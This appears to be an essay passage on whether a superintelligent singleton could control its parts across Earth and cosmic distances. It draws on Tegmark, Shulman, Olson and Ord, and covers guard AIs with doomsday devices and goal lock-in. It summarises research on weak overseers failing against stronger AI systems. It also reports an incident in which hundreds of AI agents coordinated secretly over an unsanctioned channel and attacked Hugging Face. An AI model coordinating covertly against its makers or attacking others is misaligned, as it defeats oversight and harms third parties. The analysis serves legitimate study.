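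The copies resemble the genetically identical cells in a cluster of snowflake yeast. A cell gains in evolutionary terms when its twin reproduces, but two copies of a selfish person would each want to survive at the other's expense. Shulman's proposal therefore works only with emulations that care more about a common aim than about their own survival. He expected organizations to select people with suitable views and then strengthen those views through training.

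If this worked, it would also make communication delays matter less. A delegate that wants what the ruler wants, and knows enough about local conditions, can act at once without asking. Better communication is central to Tegmark's trend, but a ruler that could copy its delegates would need less of it.

Copying also has drawbacks. Resetting a delegate erases whatever it has learned since its creators saved it. Shulman would save new versions after training, but a delegate's values could change before the next round of copying. Identical copies also share flaws. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam illustrate the danger of linked failures with 100 ladders, each with a one-in-ten chance of falling. If the ladders stand separately, the chance that all of them fall is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Tying them together makes each ladder steadier, but they might then all fall at once.

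Shulman also saw a way for rivals to form a singleton by agreement. Two superorganisms that distrusted each other could send joint teams of copies to inspect both territories, and reset the teams regularly so that they couldn't use what they learned to plan an attack. In the two-bloc example, such inspections would raise *p*. More superorganisms could then join the arrangement until it covered the world.

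Tegmark has since studied a related problem of control in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), written with Joshua Engels and colleagues. The paper examines chains of AI systems in which weaker ones supervise stronger ones. The team tested oversight with four games. When the supervised system was much stronger than the first overseer, the estimated success rate was about 52% in one game and below 15% in the other three. This is a bad sign for people who hope to control a superintelligence, but it matters less for a superintelligence controlling its own modules, since it could keep them weaker than itself.

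AI agents may also coordinate when their makers intend to keep them apart. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate computing environment, used an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later joined the attack, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language account of METR's findings. The incident illustrates how a shared channel can help agents coordinate, but it lasted only several days, which is too short to test a trend that Tegmark traces over billions of years.

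### Merging with AI instead of living under it

AI might also add a level to the hierarchy of life without controlling the rest of it. In *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, Google AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that AI's arrival is a major evolutionary transition like the origin of complex cells. He sees it as the latest in a series of partnerships between people and machines. Steam engines gave societies a new source of energy, and telegraphs and electrical grids let them synchronize their activities over long distances, much as the first nervous systems did for animals.

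This is close to Tegmark's account of communication, but it doesn't lead to a single ruler. Agüera y Arcas expects AIs of many sizes that will soon outnumber people, and he regards them as a form of human intelligence because they learn from what people have written. His strongest evidence is how much people depend on technology. If a nuclear explosion in space destroyed a modern country's electronics, he writes, supply chains would collapse and mass death would follow, whereas the United States could have coped in 1924.

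Dependence alone does not meet his own definition of a transition, however, since people who rely on AI can still have children without it.

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, treat a merger of humans and AI as a future possibility. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they imagine humans supplying reproduction and energy while AI serves as the information center. They already see AI influencing people's choice of partners, careers and education, but acknowledge that the idea of a merger is speculative.

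Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains why a central AI would not be enough. An AI that coordinated human affairs without reproducing could change which people had the most children, but the combination of humans and AI would have no offspring of its own. The combination would have offspring if, for example, every child received an AI system derived from those of its parents. Natural selection could then favor the human-AI pairs that did best together. That requires many varied pairs, and a singleton by definition has no rivals.

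Rainey also considers AI systems that reproduce independently and form partnerships with people. The partners' interests might diverge, which would create a need for policing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, go further and regard uncontrolled evolution among AI systems as a grave threat. Boudry agrees about the threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. Such evolution would also endanger a ruling AI, because modules that copied themselves with small changes could come to promote their own spread instead of the AI's goals.

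Merging with AI would not guarantee people an equal say. Rainey notes that when two microbes joined to form the first complex cells, one gave rise to the nucleus, which took control, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. He warns that humans could end up like the mitochondrion, even though they created AI. Hochberg is less worried, and says that many of life's major transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable organization. If Rainey is right, people could lose control over their own lives to AI without any single AI ruling Earth.

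## How far could one power rule across space?

Signals cross the Earth so quickly that an AI could govern the whole planet from one building, but they take about 100,000 years to cross a galaxy. In chapter 6 of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark asks what kind of power could survive such delays. He calls the center of a cosmic civilization its hub and the distant parts its nodes, which might be as large as a solar system or a galaxy.

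### Slow minds with fast parts

A fly can dodge a human hand because its smaller body gives signals less distance to travel between its eyes, brain and muscles. Tegmark calls this "bigger = slower". A larger mind contains more particles and can have more complex thoughts, but thoughts that involve all of it take longer. A mind the size of a galaxy could have one such thought every 100,000 years. A mind a billion light-years wide would have time for only about ten before the expansion of space broke it up.

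The figure of ten is about right. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth today can eventually reach galaxies now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. That distance is enough for 16 one-way crossings of such a mind, or eight round trips.

Tegmark predicts that cosmic life would combine large, slow systems with small, fast ones, as animals do. People blink within a tenth of a second when something flies at their eyes, because a small circuit handles the reflex without waiting for most of the brain. Similarly, a galactic mind would leave nearly all its work to small, fast modules. If a one-kilogram computer can do a calculation, spreading it over a galaxy only adds a wait of 100,000 years to each step.

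The comparison is limited, though, because a person notices a blink almost at once and can try to suppress the next one, while a module on one side of a galaxy could act independently for 100,000 years before news of it reached the other.

### Dark energy and the limits of reach

Dark energy, whose nature nobody knows, is making space expand faster and faster. Tegmark compares a distant galaxy to a train pulling out of a station with a door open. A runner who starts close enough can catch it, but one who starts too far away never will. He estimates that even a traveler moving at the speed of light could never reach galaxies more than about 17 billion light-years away, which is close to Ord's figure.

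He also says that over 98% of the galaxies in the observable universe are out of reach, which doesn't match his other numbers. He estimates that people can see 200 billion galaxies and settle at most 10 billion, so 95% are out of reach. Ord's figures also give roughly 95%.

A civilization could reach distant galaxies and later lose contact with them. Tegmark expects that over tens of billions of years, dark energy will split a civilization of a million galaxies into thousands of regions that can't communicate with each other. The largest would be clusters of about a thousand galaxies held together by gravity. Ord estimates that the Milky Way's group of 55 galaxies will lose contact with its neighbors in around 150 billion years.

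A civilization might resist this by moving distant matter toward its center before it moves out of reach. It might also build wormholes, shortcuts through space that would keep two galaxies connected no matter how far apart they drifted. But Tegmark warns that wormholes need a hypothetical kind of matter with negative density and may be impossible.

The other loophole he names is that if dark energy eventually decays, the expansion will slow down and life could keep settling new galaxies. When he wrote the book, measurements were consistent with constant dark energy. Results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey in Arizona, have since cast doubt on that. *Study of dynamical dark energy* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) combines them with observations of supernovae and the afterglow of the Big Bang, and finds evidence for changing dark energy at 2.1 to 3.7 sigma,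 depending on the supernova data and the model. At 3 sigma, chance alone would produce so large a discrepancy about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually wait for 5 sigma before announcing a discovery.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how astronomers calibrate the supernovae. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) lists one combination of data whose significance fell from 4.2 to 3.3 sigma after a recalibration. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) argues that the data show a departure from the expected expansion history but can't show whether changing dark energy or a different law of gravity caused it.

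Weaker dark energy might not be enough to open Tegmark's loophole. Cosmologists describe dark energy by *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. Ord explains that for any *w* between −1 and −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies are ever reachable. The loophole requires *w* to rise above −1/3 and stay there. Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (June 2026) reported that the acceleration continues. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (November 2026) described new evidence that expansion may be slowing, and a remote possibility that it will reverse and the universe collapse. Even if the loophole is real and removes the isolation, messages between galaxies would still take millions of years.

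### How much of a civilization could answer to its center

The physicist S. Jay Olson has calculated how much of an expanding civilization could ever exchange signals with its home galaxy. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) sets a total limit equal to the distance that light can still cover, which he estimates at 16.6 billion light-years. Ships and signals both use up part of this limit, because both take time. Distances are given as they stand today, leaving out the later expansion of space.

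Suppose ships leave home at a speed *v*, measured as a fraction of the speed of light, and found a colony at distance *R*. During the trip, light could have covered *R*/*v*, so that much of the budget is gone. Each signal between the colony and home then uses up another *R*. If there is time for exactly *n* signals, one after another, then

*R*/*v* + *nR* = 16.6 billion light-years.

Solving for *R* gives 16.6*v*/(1 + *vn*). With *n* = 0, this is the civilization's final radius, 16.6*v*. The colonies that can manage *n* signals therefore lie no farther out than 1/(1 + *vn*) times the final radius. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so their share of the final volume is 1/(1 + *vn*)³.

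Expanding at half the speed of light, the civilization eventually extends 8.3 billion light-years from home. Colonies within about 5.5 billion light-years can send a signal home, and those within about 4.2 billion can also get a reply. Supervising a colony takes at least three signals: a report, an order, and a second report showing whether the colony obeyed. The table shows the share of the final volume in which each stage is possible.

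| Speed of expansion | Can signal home | Can also get a reply | Can also report back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 58% | 46% |
| 0.26 | 50% | 28% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Close to 1 | 12.5% | 4% | 2% |

The home civilization could still send instructions to colonies it will never hear from, since its signals would overtake the ships. But it could not adjust those instructions to anything the colonies did. If the ships travel at half the speed of light, this applies to 70% of the volume they can reach.

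Expanding slowly would let a ruler supervise a larger share of the civilization, but both the civilization and the supervised part would be smaller. The volume from which settlements can report back is about 18 times larger if the civilization expands at half the speed of light than at a tenth. A ruler who wanted control would do better to expand quickly and then stop. Olson makes a similar point about a superintelligence that cares only about its home galaxy. It would presumably not build settlements that can't signal home, because they would be worthless to it.

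For nearby galaxies, the delay is a bigger problem than the number of signals. Olson calculates that the Milky Way could exchange about 2,770 signals with NGC 300, a galaxy 6 million light-years away, but each would take at least 6 million years to arrive. It could exchange about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away. Only regions that gravity holds together, such as a single galaxy or cluster, can keep exchanging signals without a limit on their number.

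A chain of regional centers, each supervising its neighbors, could extend control further than any one center could, but the home galaxy still couldn't check the far end.

### Rewards at a distance

A hub that can't manage its nodes in detail might still give them reasons to cooperate. Trade has done this on Earth. In Tegmark's example, producing a kilogram of silver costs as much as producing 300 kilograms of copper in one region, but only as much as 100 in another. If the regions trade 1 kilogram of silver for 200 kilograms of copper, the first gets its silver for two thirds of what it would cost to produce, and the second gets twice as much copper as it could have produced for the same cost.

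Two regions both gain from trading goods only when the relative costs of producing those goods differ between them. A superintelligence that could rearrange particles into any material would have little reason to ship silver between solar systems, because it could turn copper into silver locally. Tegmark guesses that almost nothing but information would be worth sending long distances, except matter for projects such as holding galaxies together.

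Information would still be valuable if it took enormous amounts of computation to produce. The hub could offer its nodes scientific answers, new technology, defense, and backup copies of their minds. In return, the nodes could work on problems whose answers the hub was willing to wait thousands or millions of years for.

Defense looks like a weak reward because help from the hub would usually come too late. A node 1,000 light-years away would wait at least 2,000 years after calling for help. If the reward is technology, the nodes would need the hub less once they had it, so the hub would have to keep inventing things that they couldn't invent themselves.

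Olson's limit could also undermine cooperation. If a hub and a node take turns doing large calculations for each other, and both know which exchange will be the last, neither has a selfish reason to do the work for that one, because the other can no longer retaliate. Neither then has a selfish reason to do the work for the exchange before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange. Cooperation could survive if the two sides were unsure when contact would end or cared about each other's success. It would also be easier within a galaxy, where expansion sets no final exchange.

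### Guards that punish without orders

Tegmark suggests that a hub could also control its nodes by threat instead of reward, as Rome controlled its provinces. Troops from Rome took a long time to reach distant provinces, so the empire let local troops and loyal officials punish disobedience on the spot. A hub could station a guard AI near each node to do the same. Roman commanders sometimes turned their armies against the emperor, and a clever guard might also rebel, so Tegmark suggests guards that are loyal because they are "relatively dumb". They would only check whether the node had obeyed the rules and, if it hadn't, set off a doomsday device.

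For a node the size of a solar system, the device could be a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a burnt-out star. If a white dwarf's mass rises above about 1.4 times the Sun's, it explodes as a supernova. The hub would install one with a mass just below this limit, and the guard would add enough mass to detonate it if the node failed to deliver its quota of, say, mathematical proofs. For a galaxy, the hub could put many compact objects into tight orbits around the central black hole. Colliding them would produce gas that fed the black hole and turned it into a quasar, whose radiation might make much of the galaxy uninhabitable.

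A fixed rule has the advantage that a simple guard could use it to collect a tax in proofs from a much cleverer node, because checking a finished proof is mechanical even when finding one is very hard. The guard would be worse at detecting a secret plan to disable it, because that requires understanding what the node is doing. In the oversight games that Tegmark later studied with Engels and colleagues, weak overseers usually failed against much stronger systems.

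The guard also needs more than a simple program. Even if the white dwarf were within a millionth of the limit, it would need about half the Earth's mass to reach it. The guard would have to keep that much material ready and stop the node from stealing it or moving the star. The node would need to inspect the device to believe the threat, and the inspection might show it how to disarm it.

Punishing a rebellion with the quasar would also be slow. In a galaxy 100,000 light-years across, news from the edge would take 50,000 years to reach the center, and the radiation would take another 50,000 to come back. The rebels would have 100,000 years to build shelters, and the radiation would also hit nodes that had obeyed.

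The risk of a mistake adds up over such periods. A guard with a one-in-a-million chance of firing by accident each year has a 63% chance of doing so within a million years. To keep the risk below 10% over a billion years, the hub would need to reduce the yearly chance to about one in 10 billion.

An automatic guard makes the hub's threat credible, but the threat may still bring the hub less than trade would. Suppose a node would give the hub benefits worth 5 under threat and 3 through voluntary trade, and that a guard uses resources worth 1. If *f* is the chance that the guard destroys the node by mistake before it provides any benefits, the threat is worth 5(1 − *f*) − 1, which is more than 3 only if *f* is below 20%. A node too far away to signal home can't send the hub anything, so a guard there would make sense only if the hub cared about the node's behavior for its own sake.

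Tegmark concludes that physics doesn't seem to rule out either rewards or threats, so the outcome will depend on which goals and values prevail. His "dumb" guards would make a distant threat possible in principle, but they would need to be far more reliable and better equipped than that word suggests.

### Goals in place of orders

Some writers doubt that anything could hold a civilization together over such distances. The philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued in a 2018 paper in *Futures* that space colonies would diverge in biology and ideology, and that no central government could police them. Each colony would then have reason to fear the others and might strike first.

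A related argument comes from the search for aliens. In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart rejected explanations for their absence that depend on their preferences. The inhabitants of one planet might not have been interested in space travel in 600,000 BC, he wrote, but their descendants a thousand years later might have felt differently. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of applying an explanation that could fit one culture to every culture for all time. They were not writing about central rule, but anyone who predicts a single lasting government for a galaxy also has to explain why its cultures would not change.

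Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could preserve detailed goals exactly. It could also run institutions that pursued those goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. If every ship carried the same goals, distant colonies could pursue the hub's aims without ever hearing from it, even where Olson's calculation rules out supervision.

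A power's goals could change as each colony copies them to the next. Tegmark describes settlers who travel 10 light-years in 20 years and then spend 10 years building the next ships. Crossing a galaxy would take about 10,000 such steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of altering the goals, only about 37% of the colonies at the far side would still have the original ones.

Finnveden and colleagues discuss using digital error correction and redundancy to protect a machine's goals from errors. In a simple version, the machine keeps three copies of its goals and regularly corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of developing the same error between checks, the chance that the error appears in at least two copies and spreads to any third is only about three in a million. More copies reduce that chance further.

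This protects the record of a goal better than its meaning. A colony told to "protect life" might meet kinds of life that nobody had imagined when the instruction was written, and two colonies with identical records might reach different conclusions. Ord also sees a risk that a long-lived civilization's values will drift, possibly so far that the original civilization could be said to have been replaced. He thinks a civilization would need to set its outposts on a good course before they lost touch, but that isolation would at least stop a disaster in one region from spreading to others.

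Under Bostrom's definition, colonies with the same built-in goals could count as one singleton while they stayed in touch, and as many separate ones once they lost contact. Either way, this would be an odd kind of rule, because the colonies would never follow if the founders changed their minds.

### When civilizations meet

One civilization might also meet another that began elsewhere. Tegmark thinks this may never happen, since he suspects that humans are alone in the observable universe, though he calls this a minority view. By Ord's figures, a civilization that began expanding today could meet humanity's descendants only if it were now within about 33 billion light-years of Earth, twice the distance that light leaving Earth today can reach.

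Tegmark doubts that one superintelligent civilization could easily conquer another if they met. Both would probably have reached the technological limits set by physics long before then, so neither would have the kind of advantage that helped Europeans conquer much of the world. One side might still be stronger because it controlled far more galaxies, but those resources would take millions or billions of years to reach the border, which would favor whoever was already there. The two sides might also have little to fight over. If both wanted to prove theorems, for example, they could share their results without losing anything.

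Tegmark imagines civilizations competing through persuasion. If they are open to argument, the goals of the more persuasive one could spread through the other's territory at the speed of light, faster than any ship could settle it. He expects such assimilation to be voluntary and to leave the assimilated civilization better off.

That outcome requires both sides to be open-minded. A civilization that had locked in its goals could gain territory by persuading others but could not lose any by being persuaded. Persuasive ideas can also be false. Earlier in the same chapter, Tegmark describes "cosmic spam", messages that trick a young civilization into building a machine that takes it over, and he advises being deeply suspicious of any signal from aliens. A civilization that followed this advice might refuse to listen to its neighbors.
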